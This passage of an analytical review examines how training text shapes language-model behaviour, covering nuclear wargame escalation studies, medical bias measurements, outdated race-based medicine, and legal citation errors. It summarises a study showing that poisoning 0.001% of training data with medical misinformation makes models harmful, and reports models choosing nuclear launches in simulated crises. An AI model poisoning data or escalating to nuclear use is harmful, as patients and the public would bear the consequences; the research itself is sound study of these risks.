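Japanese made a large difference when a launch would have been useful but not essential, but little difference to Sonnet when only a launch could prevent defeat. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less in Japanese when Alpha was winning easily, 13% of the time against 53% in English. Five of the nine models showed no language effect. Four of these launched almost every time in every language. The fifth, Gemini Flash 3, sometimes did not launch in English, yet it launched no less often in Japanese.

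The English results alone suggest that an instruction to win does not explain escalation by itself. All nine models had that instruction, but when Alpha was level with Beta or ahead, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. That difference must come from the models.

#### The two-by-two test

A Japanese prompt changes the language the model reads and, usually, the language it reasons in. To separate these effects, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to write its analysis in, and tried all four combinations of prompt and analysis language. This test used the version in which Alpha is winning easily, not the evenly matched version that produced the fall from 93% to 17%.

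| | Analysis in English | Analysis in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% launched | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Changing the language of the analysis cut launches by about 65 percentage points, averaged over the rows, while changing the language of the prompt cut them by about 22, averaged over the columns. The prompts in the top row are all in English and differ only in the language they name, so that row involved no translation. This makes it especially useful, because Claude had translated the other prompts, and a slightly gentler Japanese version could have influenced the main results.

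Without any order about language, Sonnet launched 40% of the time in this version of the crisis (top-left cell). Ordering it to analyse the problem in English, which it presumably would have done anyway, raised that to 93%, even though the order had nothing to do with war. Touchent suggests that forcing a deliberate analysis in English makes the model concentrate on winning. Whatever the reason, such a large effect from an innocuous sentence should make us cautious about any launch rate from a single prompt.

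#### From language to corpus

Some evidence supports Touchent's suggestion that the restraint comes from Japanese writing about the victims of nuclear weapons. When Alpha was winning easily, Sonnet used moral language in 80% of its Japanese answers and 43% of its English ones. In English, it launched in 1 of the 13 answers that used moral language and 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent also looked at Wikipedia, which is probably in every model's corpus. Japanese has a prefix for things and people exposed to the atomic bombs, and Japanese Wikipedia has articles, with no English equivalent, on bombed pianos and streetcars.

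None of this shows that such texts caused the restraint. The count of moral words shows only that they went together with restraint, since the model produced its reasoning and its decision in the same answer. Some of the results fit the explanation badly:

- French also cut Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was winning easily, and 93% of the French answers contained moral language. French has no comparable literature of survivors.
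- Among 8,646 written explanations, the Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared once.
- If Wikipedia was in every corpus, then five models had read about the pianos and streetcars and showed no language effect.
- Gemini Pro's restraint in Japanese came with arguments that a launch was unnecessary, without any mention of victims.

Touchent's answer to the second point is that a corpus might teach a model a way of talking about nuclear weapons without the model citing particular events. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test from the outside, because a model could mention Hiroshima or leave it out without contradicting the explanation.

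Post-training could produce the same pattern. Developers may have rewarded different behaviour in different languages, or done most of their post-training in English on tasks that reward finding the winning move. The experiment is good evidence that the language a model reasons in can change its decision, but attributing that change to Japanese writing about the bomb is not an especially secure inference.

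### Naming a country

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced the invented countries with real ones. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the data company Scale AI. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. They made 9,514 prompts from these by changing which state the model was advising and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

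In a crisis, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both are Chinese models. Almost all of the nuclear choices across the models were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

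That 2% isn't directly comparable with Payne's 95%, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each of 31 decisions had an independent 2% chance of resulting in nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used at least once in 1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47% of games. The number of opportunities could therefore explain a fair part of the gap.

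The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. A model that gave its most common answer to each prompt 85% of the time would give the same answer in all five runs on about 44% of prompts (0.85⁵), and in at least four runs on about 84%. In fact, at least four runs agreed on only 67% of prompts, so the answers to some prompts varied much more than in this example. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A study with only a few games per condition could easily mistake this variation for an effect.

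The name of the country had the strongest effect. Across the eight models, the average share of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the share by at most about 8 percentage points, and the change was significant for only three models.

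This is the closest any of these experiments comes to detecting the influence of the training corpus. The scenarios were identical apart from the country's name, so the models must have treated North Korea differently because of something they had learned about it, and models learn most facts about countries in pretraining. News coverage of North Korea is full of nuclear threats. A model that learned about the country mainly from such coverage may suggest more threats because they usually follow the name in its training text.

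But an association with a country differs from a general tendency to escalate. It isn't necessarily a mistake either, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. In a small set of answers the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences a bias, and they say they cannot explain why the models differ because the developers have not disclosed their training data and procedures.

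In an earlier CSIS benchmark on foreign policy more generally, models often recommended more escalation and intervention to the United States and Britain than to Russia and China. In the nuclear benchmark, by contrast, the United States had the lowest share of nuclear options of any country. The corpus could explain both results, since much has been written about both American military interventions and North Korean nuclear threats. But because this explanation can fit either pattern after the fact, it doesn't deserve much confidence until someone has used it to predict a result in advance.

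### One model in several tests

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the situations while keeping the model roughly constant.

| Test | GPT-5.2's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Reached that level in every game |
| Touchent, in English | Launched in every run, whether losing, level or winning |
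| Jensen and colleagues | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The units differ and the researchers may have used different settings, but it would be hard to describe GPT-5.2 as simply hawkish or dovish. It was the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games and among the least restrained in Touchent's test. The obvious difference is the consequences of a launch. In Touchent's crisis, a launch guaranteed victory, nobody could retaliate and there were no later rounds. The CSIS scenarios had no winner and no score.

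The game matters a great deal, probably more than much of the coverage of "bloodthirsty" AI suggests, but models also behave differently in the same scenario. Claude Opus refused to launch in two versions of the crisis in which GPT-5.2 always launched, and GLM chose nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE on identical prompts. These differences come from the models, but none of the experiments shows whether the training corpus causes them.

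### The missing experiment

When researchers replace one company's model with another's, the corpus changes, but so do the post-training, the model's size and much else. Even comparing GPT-4-Base with GPT-4 mainly shows the effect of post-training, because the two presumably share most of their pretraining text. To isolate the effect of the corpus, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their pretraining text.

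The obvious candidate for removal is the strategic literature that Panda and Reddie suspect. A team could start with an open corpus such as Olmo 3's, find the documents about deterrence and nuclear strategy, and train several versions of a base model:

1. One reads the full corpus.
2. One reads the corpus without the strategic literature, with the same number of tokens of unrelated text in its place.
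3. One reads accounts of crises that leaders defused in place of the strategic literature.
4. One reads the full strategic literature but loses an equal amount of other political writing, chosen at random.

The replacement text keeps the amount of training equal. The last version is a control. If removing random political writing changes escalation just as much, the effect isn't specific to the strategic literature. A further version in which the strategic literature appears ten times would also help, because these texts are probably a tiny fraction of the corpus and removing them might have an effect too small to detect. A steady rise in escalation as the texts appear zero, one and ten times would be difficult to explain except as an effect of the texts themselves.

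The team would then give each base model the same post-training and test it before and after. If the models differed only before post-training, the corpus would matter mainly for base models. If they still differed afterwards, its influence would have survived post-training. The tests should include the four combinations of goals and menus that League and Dawson propose, because the corpus might affect behaviour only when the model has something to win.

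Testing would be cheap. A team would need about 900 independent answers from each model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in nuclear options from 20% to 15%, and the CSIS researchers collected far more. Training would be expensive, especially because each version would need several runs. Two runs on the same corpus can produce somewhat different models, and the team could otherwise mistake that variation for an effect of the text. Small models would reduce the cost, and Kim and colleagues used them to connect corpora with scores on school science questions. But a very small model may not understand a nuclear crisis well enough for its choices to be informative.

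Comparing an ordinary model with one that developers have adapted to defence text would be cheaper still. The comparison would test how adding military text late in training changes a model's behaviour, which would be useful to anyone buying such a system. It would not show whether the ordinary model learned to escalate from the writings of Schelling and Kahn.

Deciding what to remove is also a problem. Strategic ideas appear in newspaper columns, history books, film reviews and discussions of board games. A narrow filter would miss most of them, and a broad one would remove much of the text that teaches the model about international politics. The second model might then escalate less only because it had learned too little about the options. To rule this out, the team would have to check that every version could explain what each move meant and predict its likely consequences. The team should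 also train a separate version with war reporting removed. If models learn about war mainly from journalism, as the open corpora suggest, removing strategic writing might change little, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the corpus has no effect.

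## Medicine: whether frequency in the text predicts what models say

Medicine has small versions of the experiment that is missing for war. Researchers have counted what medical text contains, and a few have trained models on different text to see what changes. Most start from the claim that a model repeats the associations that are most frequent in its training text. If lupus appears near "women" ten times as often as near "men" in a corpus, a model trained on it should describe a woman when asked for a typical lupus patient.

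Regulators often assume that a model will reproduce the biases in its training data. Keeling (2023), in *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine*, quotes the US Food and Drug Administration's warning that medical software is "prone to mirroring biases present in the data". Keeling thinks the assumption suits older systems, which learn one task from labelled examples. Such a system, if trained on few pictures of dark skin, will probably be bad at diagnosing conditions on dark skin. Language models learn from text about almost everything, which makes it harder to trace a bias to one feature of the data.

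The simple claim can be written as a formula. Let C(d, g) be the co-occurrence of disease d and group g, meaning the number of times their names appear near each other in the corpus. The probability that the model names group g when asked about disease d should then be roughly

P(g | d) ≈ C(d, g) / Σₕ C(d, h)

where the sum runs over all the groups. A weaker version predicts only the order, so that the group with the most mentions comes first in the model's answers too.

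### Diabetes as a worked example

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often 89 diseases were mentioned near demographic groups in the Pile, an open English corpus of 825 gigabytes. Their main count included a disease and a group whenever both appeared within a 250-token window. They found reliable US prevalence figures for 15 of the diseases. They then measured the probability that various models assigned to sentences such as "diabetes patients are usually Asian in America", using ten wordings for each group.

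The table shows their figures for diabetes, with the ranking from Meta's Llama 3 70B. The fourth column, calculated from their counts, shows diabetes's share of each group's mentions across the 15 diseases.

| Group | Real cases per 10,000 people | Mentions near diabetes | Diabetes as a share of the group's mentions | Llama 3's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 860 | 129,358 | 21.9% | 2nd |
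| Black | 1,310 | 73,293 | 20.7% | 3rd |
| Hispanic | 1,320 | 24,370 | 25.5% | 5th |
| Asian | 1,140 | 28,723 | 27.3% | 1st |
| Indigenous | 2,350 | 13,062 | 24.9% | 4th |

Indigenous Americans have the highest rate of diabetes and the fewest mentions, while white Americans have the lowest rate and the most mentions. Chen and colleagues compared such rankings with Kendall's tau, which checks whether two rankings put each pair of groups in the same order:

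τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Five groups make ten pairs. The corpus ranking and the real one put only one pair in the same order, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Llama 3's ranking matches the real one on two pairs, for a τ of −0.6, and the corpus ranking on seven, for a τ of 0.4.

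This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model follows its training text instead of the facts. Two random orderings of five groups reach a τ of 0.4 or more about 24% of the time. The raw counts also partly reflect the size of each group, since most Americans are white. The fourth column adjusts for group size, and its ranking has a τ of zero with Llama 3's.

Llama 3 ranked Asian patients first and Hispanic patients last for all 15 diseases, from arthritis to covid-19. It also ranked women above men for every disease, including heart attacks, which are almost twice as common in men. Its diabetes ranking therefore seems to depend on which word is more probable in that kind of sentence, and very little on diabetes. Llama 3 was also trained on a different corpus from the Pile, so its rankings aren't a fair test of the claim.

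### Models with a known corpus

Pythia and Mamba are fairer tests because these two model families trained only on the Pile. Even for these models, Chen and colleagues describe the agreement between corpus and model on the top racial group as "generally poor". The corpus and the models both rank Pacific Islanders last. But the models rank Hispanic patients second from last for almost all 89 diseases, while the corpus ranks Indigenous patients second from last for 86 of them.

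The models' rankings had a near-zero correlation with real prevalence. They usually correlated better with the corpus, especially for gender. So the corpus had some influence, but the paper's introduction overstates it by saying that differences in the corpus align with the models' outputs.

Two other results fit poorly with the simple claim that frequency in the text predicts what models say. Larger models generally followed the corpus less closely than smaller ones, although one would expect a larger model to learn the proportions better. Agreement was also no closer for diseases the corpus mentions often, where a model has the most text to learn from.

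Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, made a similar comparison using RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. They counted racial and gender terms near 18 diseases and compared the counts with the patients GPT-4 invented when asked for a typical case. Relative to real prevalence, Black patients with hypertension were slightly overrepresented in the corpus and hugely overrepresented in GPT-4's cases. Hispanic patients with tuberculosis were underrepresented in the corpus but overrepresented in GPT-4's cases.

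Frequency in the text, exaggerated by the model, could explain the hypertension result but not the tuberculosis result. Hansen and colleagues suggest that models may connect a group with a disease indirectly. If some texts link a group with poverty and others link poverty with tuberculosis, a model could combine the two, and a count of direct co-occurrences would miss the connection. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for GPT-4, because its training corpus is not public.

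### Adding hospital notes

Comparing a finished model with a count cannot show that the text caused the answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, came closer by changing the text. They started with SciBERT, a small model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on about 2 million notes from a Boston hospital's intensive care patients. Models of this type fill in blanks instead of continuing a passage. The team gave them sentences about eight medical topics with the patient's sex left blank, and scored each possible word as

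score = log(p / p₀)

where p is the word's probability in a sentence about the topic and p₀ is the probability the model would have given it anyway. A positive score means that the topic makes the word more likely.

Before SciBERT was trained on the notes, mentioning hypertension made both male and female words about 1.5 times as likely as usual (scores of 0.41 and 0.44). After training, the score for male words was 0.44, but the score for female words fell to −0.40, which means they were about a third less likely than usual. Men and women have hypertension at roughly equal rates, but 56% of the patients with hypertension in the notes were men. The number of topics with a significant gap between the sexes rose from two to seven out of eight.

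This is the best evidence so far that training text creates such associations, because the model's before and after versions differ only in the added training. Zhang and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards the majority sex in the notes, which fits six of the topics. For painkillers, 57% of the patients were men, but the model showed no significant gap. For mental illness, 51.6% were women, but the model still moved towards male words. Perhaps it partly learned that intensive care notes are usually about men, whatever the illness, even though the score is supposed to correct for this.

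The size of the shift is also a problem for the formula. The retrained model predicted male words almost exclusively, which a 56% majority would not justify. But a small imbalance in the text can become a very large one in the answers, depending on how the model chooses its words. A model that has learned the proportion perfectly will write "he" in about 56 notes out of 100 if it draws its answers at random, but in all 100 if it always picks the likelier word. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4 and hypertension.

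*Assessing gender bias in medical and scientific masked language models with StereoSet* (Robinson, 2021) compared six models on a test of everyday stereotypes, where 100 is the best score. Two general models scored 57 and 62, three trained on hospital notes scored between 50 and 55, and SciBERT scored 56. Robinson thinks the notes probably caused their lower scores, but says the way the models were built could also be responsible. The test also penalises nonsensical answers, so a model trained mainly on hospital shorthand could lose points for handling ordinary sentences badly, even if it is no more biased.

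#### The ClinicalBERT audit

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues. ClinicalBERT is another small model trained on notes from the same hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "white male" or "Black female", and measured how the description changed the probability of words like "refused". Soetan then checked whether each change went in the same direction as the difference in the notes.

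In 7 of 12 comparisons, frequency in the text did not predict what the model said. The word "refused", for example, appears 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens in the notes of Black patients and 7.8 times in those of white patients, yet the model assigned it a lower probability when the sentence described a Black patient. Across a larger set of 32 findings, Soetan counts 21 contradictions between the text and the model's output, and concludes that the model generated most of the bias instead of inheriting it. If that is right, rebalancing the training data would do little to reduce the bias.

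The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. If the model and the corpus were unrelated, chance alone would produce at least 7 contradictions in 12 about 39% of the time. The larger set is hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere counts 17 significant findings, not 32. The counts are also tiny for some groups. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 tokens, which implies that each occurrence of a word added 4.76 to its rate and that the whole sample was about 2,100 tokens, or a few pages. With a sample that small, one nurse's choice of words could reverse the direction of a comparison.

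The result for "refused" in Black patients' notes is based on more text, so it needs a different explanation. Soetan took each patient's race from the hospital's database, not from the note. A note might read "patient refused medication" without mentioning race, so ClinicalBERT could not connect the refusal with a Black patient. The database would then show a strong association that the training text did not contain.

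### What a count leaves out

Negation, like hospital databases, can make a count differ from what a model could learn. "Black patients do not have a higher pain threshold" has the same words close together as the false claim it rejects, so both sentences add to the count, though a capable model should distinguish them. This could be one reason larger models followed the Pile's counts less closely, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

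Writers also leave out what they take for granted. In RedPajama, only 8.2% of disease mentions had a racial term within a 100-word window. Of the racial terms that appeared, 45.7% referred to Black people, who are about 12% of the US population, and 37.7% to white people, who are about 58%. Hansen and colleagues suggest that authors often mention race only when a patient isn't white. If so, a model may learn that a patient with no stated race is probably white, and counting the word "white" would not reveal that.

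Ambiguous words make these counts less reliable. "White" appears in "white blood cells" and "black" describes many things besides people. Chen and colleagues tried software that distinguishes these uses, but it was too slow for a corpus of that size. They found white people mentioned most for 87 of 89 diseases, while Hansen and colleagues found Black people mentioned most overall. The two teams used different corpora, diseases and word lists, so both could be right. But since careful counts can differ on which group the text mentions most, a mismatch between a count and a model's output is weak evidence that the text had no influence.

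Even the real-world prevalence figures contain errors. In the *Cross-Care* data, the rate of chronic kidney disease among Indigenous Americans is zero, which must reflect a gap in the survey, so they rank last for the disease. The data also put the rate of perforated ulcers among white Americans at 5.7%, which is far too high for a medical emergency and probably covers ulcers of all kinds.

Later training can also change the answer without any change in the pretraining corpus. The base version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, ranked Black patients first for 51 of the 89 diseases and white patients first for the other 38. After training on example conversations, it ranked white patients first for 87. The rest of the order barely moved, so the base model had probably rated the two groups almost equally, and a small change was enough to swap them. Switching to French had an even larger effect,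 with the base model ranking white patients first for all 89 diseases. As in the Japanese wargame prompts, the wording seems to determine which associations a model draws on.

### Patients who differ only in identity

For doctors, whether a model would treat two otherwise identical patients differently matters more than which group it depicts. Researchers test this by writing one case, changing only the description of the patient, and comparing the model's answers.

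Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients, which they note mirrors real disparities in care. In one sense these predictions may have been accurate. Keeling describes research showing that the US health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so a good forecast of spending would show a gap. The harm comes from using the forecast to decide who needs care. In the case Keeling describes, a programme used cost as a stand-in for need, and Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify.

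*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) concerns advice rather than forecasts. Three specialists from Canada and the United Kingdom rated GPT-4o's July 2024 answers to questions about pain relief, access to care and end-of-life planning. They found bias in a substantial proportion of answers, at similar rates for questions about ethnicity, age and diagnosis.

The title of that study describes the model as perpetuating bias, and the introduction suggests that the bias comes from the training data. But neither that study nor the one by Yang and colleagues varied the training data, so they cannot show where the models learned to respond to a patient's identity. The wargames have the same limitation in tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

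Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) varied the training corpus in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*. They built HC4, a medical corpus of 89 billion tokens, mostly from journal articles and abstracts. They trained nine small models from scratch, using three designs and three corpora: HC4 and two general web collections, SlimPajama and FineWeb. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, and none had post-training.

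The team adapted exam questions about patients in pain, adding an ethnicity, sex or age to some versions and leaving others neutral. For each group, they counted the drugs that became significantly more probable than in the neutral version and subtracted the number that became significantly less probable. A positive score means the model leaned towards prescribing more to that group.

The training corpus clearly affected what the models prescribed. Models trained on HC4 tended to prescribe more pain relief when the patient was Black, while those trained on web text tended to prescribe less, particularly of drugs other than opioids. For elderly patients, the HC4 models leaned strongly against prescribing opioids, while the web models leaned towards giving pain relief. Because these models differ in little besides text and design, this is much better evidence that the corpus shapes behaviour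 than any of the wargames provide.

It is not evidence for the frequency claim, however, because the team did not count how often each corpus connects each group with painkillers. The direction of the results is also puzzling. Deb and Rodman (2024) point out in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* that physicians undertreat Black patients' pain, so a model that copied medical practice should prescribe less. One possible explanation is that journals publish many articles about this undertreatment. A small model might learn from them to associate "Black" with "opioid" without learning that the articles are about too few prescriptions.

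Results also differed by model design. The Llama design trained on FineWeb favoured opioids for every ethnicity except Asian, while the other FineWeb models mostly showed the opposite bias. Maslenkova and colleagues say they cannot explain why the same text produced different biases. Chance is a serious possible explanation, since they trained each combination only once. The models were tiny, with under 180 million weights, and the team suspects that larger ones would be less affected by a patient's identity.

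### Outdated medicine

Facts that have changed allow a cleaner test, because the right answer is clear and the old one is easy to recognise. The race-adjusted kidney formula is the best-known case. Its 2009 version multiplied estimated kidney function by 1.159 for Black patients, raising a result of 55 to 64. A result below 60 for three months or more counts as chronic kidney disease, so the adjustment could cause doctors to miss the disease.

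For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, repeating each question five times, between May and August 2023. All four models gave some answers based on race. When asked how to calculate kidney function, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended the old formula. Some answers included the false justification that Black people have different muscle mass and therefore more creatinine in their blood.

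The team also asked some questions with and without the patient's race, which helps to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training. The old kidney formula appeared either way, so mentioning race did not trigger it. For lung capacity, the models gave race-based answers only when the question mentioned race. In one run, for example, GPT-4's answer was that normal values for Black people were 10–15% lower than for white people.

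The training text could explain this difference. Race was a term in the old kidney formula, so almost any document that printed the full formula would have included it. Race adjustments for lung function often appear separately from the basic method, and a question that doesn't mention race might not prompt a model to mention them. This explanation is a guess, and Omiye and colleagues stress that nobody can know why the models failed on some questions and not others while the models' training remains secret.

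The models did better on some notorious topics. All four correctly denied that white people have larger brains, and almost all said that race is a social category without a clear genetic basis. But all four repeated the myth that Black people have thicker skin. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have corrected the most sensitive answers. Raters would quickly notice a racist claim about brains, but few would know the research on skin thickness.

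OpenAI's models of that period were trained mostly on text written before the end of September 2021, the month the specialist societies published their final recommendation on kidney function. That text included years of criticism of the race adjustment but almost nothing that used its replacement. Current models are trained on several more years of text, so the 2023 results probably overstate how often they recommend the old formula. A single round of testing can't show how quickly new text displaces old text in a model's answers.

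#### Guidelines and retractions

New guidelines present a similar problem on a larger scale. HC4 contains 9,377 clinical guideline documents, which make up about 0.03% of its tokens, and almost everything else is research literature. When a professional body changes its advice, a corpus gains one new document and keeps every article that followed the old advice. If frequency alone determined what a model says, the model would repeat the old advice until researchers had published many articles that used the new guideline. A model could do better by learning that guidelines outrank articles and that later guidelines replace earlier ones, but it would need to see dates and sources.

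Retracted papers are harder still, because a journal usually announces a retraction in a separate notice, and copies of the original article continue to circulate without it. Maslenkova and colleagues list filters for language, licence, subject, length and duplicates in HC4, but none for retractions. OpenAlex, the catalogue that supplied 44% of the corpus, records whether a journal has retracted a paper, but the team does not list that field among those it extracted. The catalogue data also dates from January 2024, so any paper in HC4 that has been retracted since then would still appear in its original form.

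None of this shows that models repeat retracted findings. Many retracted papers had few readers, and critics may have written more about the famous ones than their authors did. Researchers could test this by asking models about findings with known retraction dates, then comparing models whose training data ends before those dates with models whose data ends after them. If the later models still endorsed the findings, the retraction notices were probably too few or too far from the original claims to have much effect.

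### False medicine

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) tested how much false text it takes to make a model harmful. The researchers replaced a small part of a training corpus with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. According to a summary from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, corrupting just 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

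The result fits reasonably well with the claim that models repeat what appears most often in their training data, as long as one counts frequency within a subject rather than across the whole corpus. One part in 100,000 of the corpus can be a large share of its text about an uncommon subject. The study's supplement shows that the names of particular drugs are among the rarest medical terms in the Pile, while words for depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common.

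The experiment is also strong evidence that training text affects a model's answers, since the researchers changed the text and the answers got worse. It shows less about ordinary misinformation, because false claims online are mixed with corrections, jokes and arguments, and a model may learn from these that a claim is disputed.

The researchers also built a program to catch harmful answers after the model has written them. It compares the relationships stated in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The program flags any claim without a matching link as suspect. For example, it would flag an answer that said an antibiotic cures influenza.

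This method caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines R, the share of harmful content that the program catches, with P, the share of its warnings that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With recall at 0.919 and F1 at 0.857, precision is about 0.80, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. That seems acceptable if a doctor reviews the warnings, but less so if the program blocks answers automatically.

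Checking answers works without access to the corpus, whereas filtering out false text before training requires control of it. But the check is only as current as its database, and one that used a graph built before 2021 might have passed the race-adjusted kidney formula. Checking answers would also miss the kind of bias that Maslenkova and colleagues measured, because a model can recommend a strong painkiller to one patient and a weak one to another with the same injury without making a false statement.

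## Law: how old and missing cases affect answers

When specialists dropped the race adjustment from the formula for estimating kidney function, the old formula became the wrong one to use, even in recent articles. Legal texts become outdated less predictably. *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) is still the leading authority for American courts' power to strike down statutes, while the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984) in 2024. A reader can't tell from the two opinions alone which one is still good law.

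*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) formalises when one court decision can overrule another. Court A can overrule a decision of court B if A ranks above B, or if they are the same court and it is not bound by its own past decisions. A case stops binding later ones once a court with this power decides a relevant case differently. Whether a case still binds therefore depends on the ranking of the courts and on later rulings, which a model has to piece together from other documents.

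To check how later courts have treated a case, lawyers usually look it up in an index called a citator. Publishers charge for the best-known citators, such as Shepard's. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Legal Fictions* that models have trained on the text of American opinions, which is in the public domain, but probably not on the separate records about them. Page numbers can be missing too, because for many cases they are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main subscription databases. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), almost every model caught most citations to non-existent cases, but none could reliably catch a wrong page reference.

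Free legal text is still plentiful. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) collects 256 gigabytes of court opinions, contracts, agency rules and legislative records in English, much of it American. But a famous Supreme Court case also appears in newspapers, textbooks and thousands of later opinions, while a trial court's ruling on a lease may appear only once.

This suggests two claims to test. The coverage claim is that models make more mistakes about law that has less text in their training data. The age claim is that models' answers depend on the age of the law, so that they repeat rules no longer in force or misread old cases.

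### Courts and places

In 2024 Dahl and colleagues published the first large test of the coverage claim. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts and asked four models questions such as who wrote the opinion. Error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Averaged over all questions, they were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts, where trials take place.

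That ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. One question was which court had decided a case, and the citation in the prompt reveals the answer for the Supreme Court but not for the 94 district courts. GPT-4's error rate on this question ranged from 0% to 83%. When the prompt included example answers, GPT-4's average error rate on the five other questions asked at every court level was 67% for the Supreme Court, 63% for the appeals courts and 58% for the district courts, which reverses the ranking. The three weaker models still made the fewest errors on the Supreme Court, but each did about equally badly on the other two levels. GPT-4 may have declined to answer more often about obscure cases, and the team did not count refusals as errors.

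Comparing cases within one court avoids this problem. Among Supreme Court cases, three of the four models made far fewer errors on the most-cited tenth. This fits the coverage claim well, since other documents keep repeating heavily cited cases. However, the models did worst on the appeals court for the District of Columbia, which lawyers usually consider the most influential appeals court. Its influence among lawyers may not lead to more text about its cases, but nobody measured the amount of text.

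More recent tests compare countries. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit, such as a landlord keeping a deposit, and asked three late-2024 models for the relevant law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers then looked up each law and found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

The team suggests that bigger jurisdictions generate more text. The best support comes from a comparison within Australia, where 39% of answers citing the national employment statute had errors, compared with all 32 answers citing the New South Wales tenancy statute. However, the two statutes cover different subjects, and housing was the hardest subject overall. Population alone can't explain the results, because the United Kingdom has far more people than California. The way each place organises its law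 could also matter. The answers for Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, mostly a few large state codes, while those for London cited 78.

In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) tested three freely available models on two data-protection laws, the European Union's GDPR and its Saudi counterpart. When asked which article governs a given matter, the models were right 94–100% of the time on the GDPR and 7–40% on the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic or English made little difference, which means the low accuracy on the Saudi law comes from what the models learned about it, not from how well they handle Arabic.

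Alrajeh attributes the gap to how much text about each law the models trained on. The gap is large enough that this is probably right. But the Saudi law is also newer and has been amended, and because of rate limits the study collected only 372 of its 720 planned answers. The models never substituted GDPR article numbers in the 15 answers where this would have been easiest to spot. They often cited a Saudi article within a few places of the right one, which looks more like imperfect recall of the Saudi law than confusion with the GDPR.

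None of these three studies measured the training text, so the coverage claim relies on educated guesses about which laws people write about. Researchers could test the claim by counting mentions of both data-protection laws in an open corpus and putting Alrajeh's questions to a model trained on it.

### Gaps in knowledge and confident invention

A model that doesn't know a case can say so or make something up. Suppose it knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and declines to answer a share *d* of the rest. If it guesses wrongly on everything else, then

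error rate = (1 − k)(1 − d)

A model that knows 10% of the answers and never declines is wrong 90% of the time. With the same knowledge, it is wrong 18% of the time if it declines four out of five questions it can't answer. Text missing from the training data mainly lowers *k*, the share of answers the model knows. Post-training and the prompt can greatly change *d*, how often it declines when it doesn't know.

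The table gives the error rates Dahl and colleagues found for GPT-4 with and without example questions and answers in the prompt.

| Task | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the author, with examples | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Give the citation, with examples | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Quote the opinion, no examples | 31% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Quote the opinion, with examples | 85% | 64% | 74% |

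GPT-4 cannot have memorised quotations from 99.9% of district court opinions, so it must nearly always have declined to answer when given no examples. When given examples, it produced answers from the same training data, apparently because the examples implied that an answer was expected.

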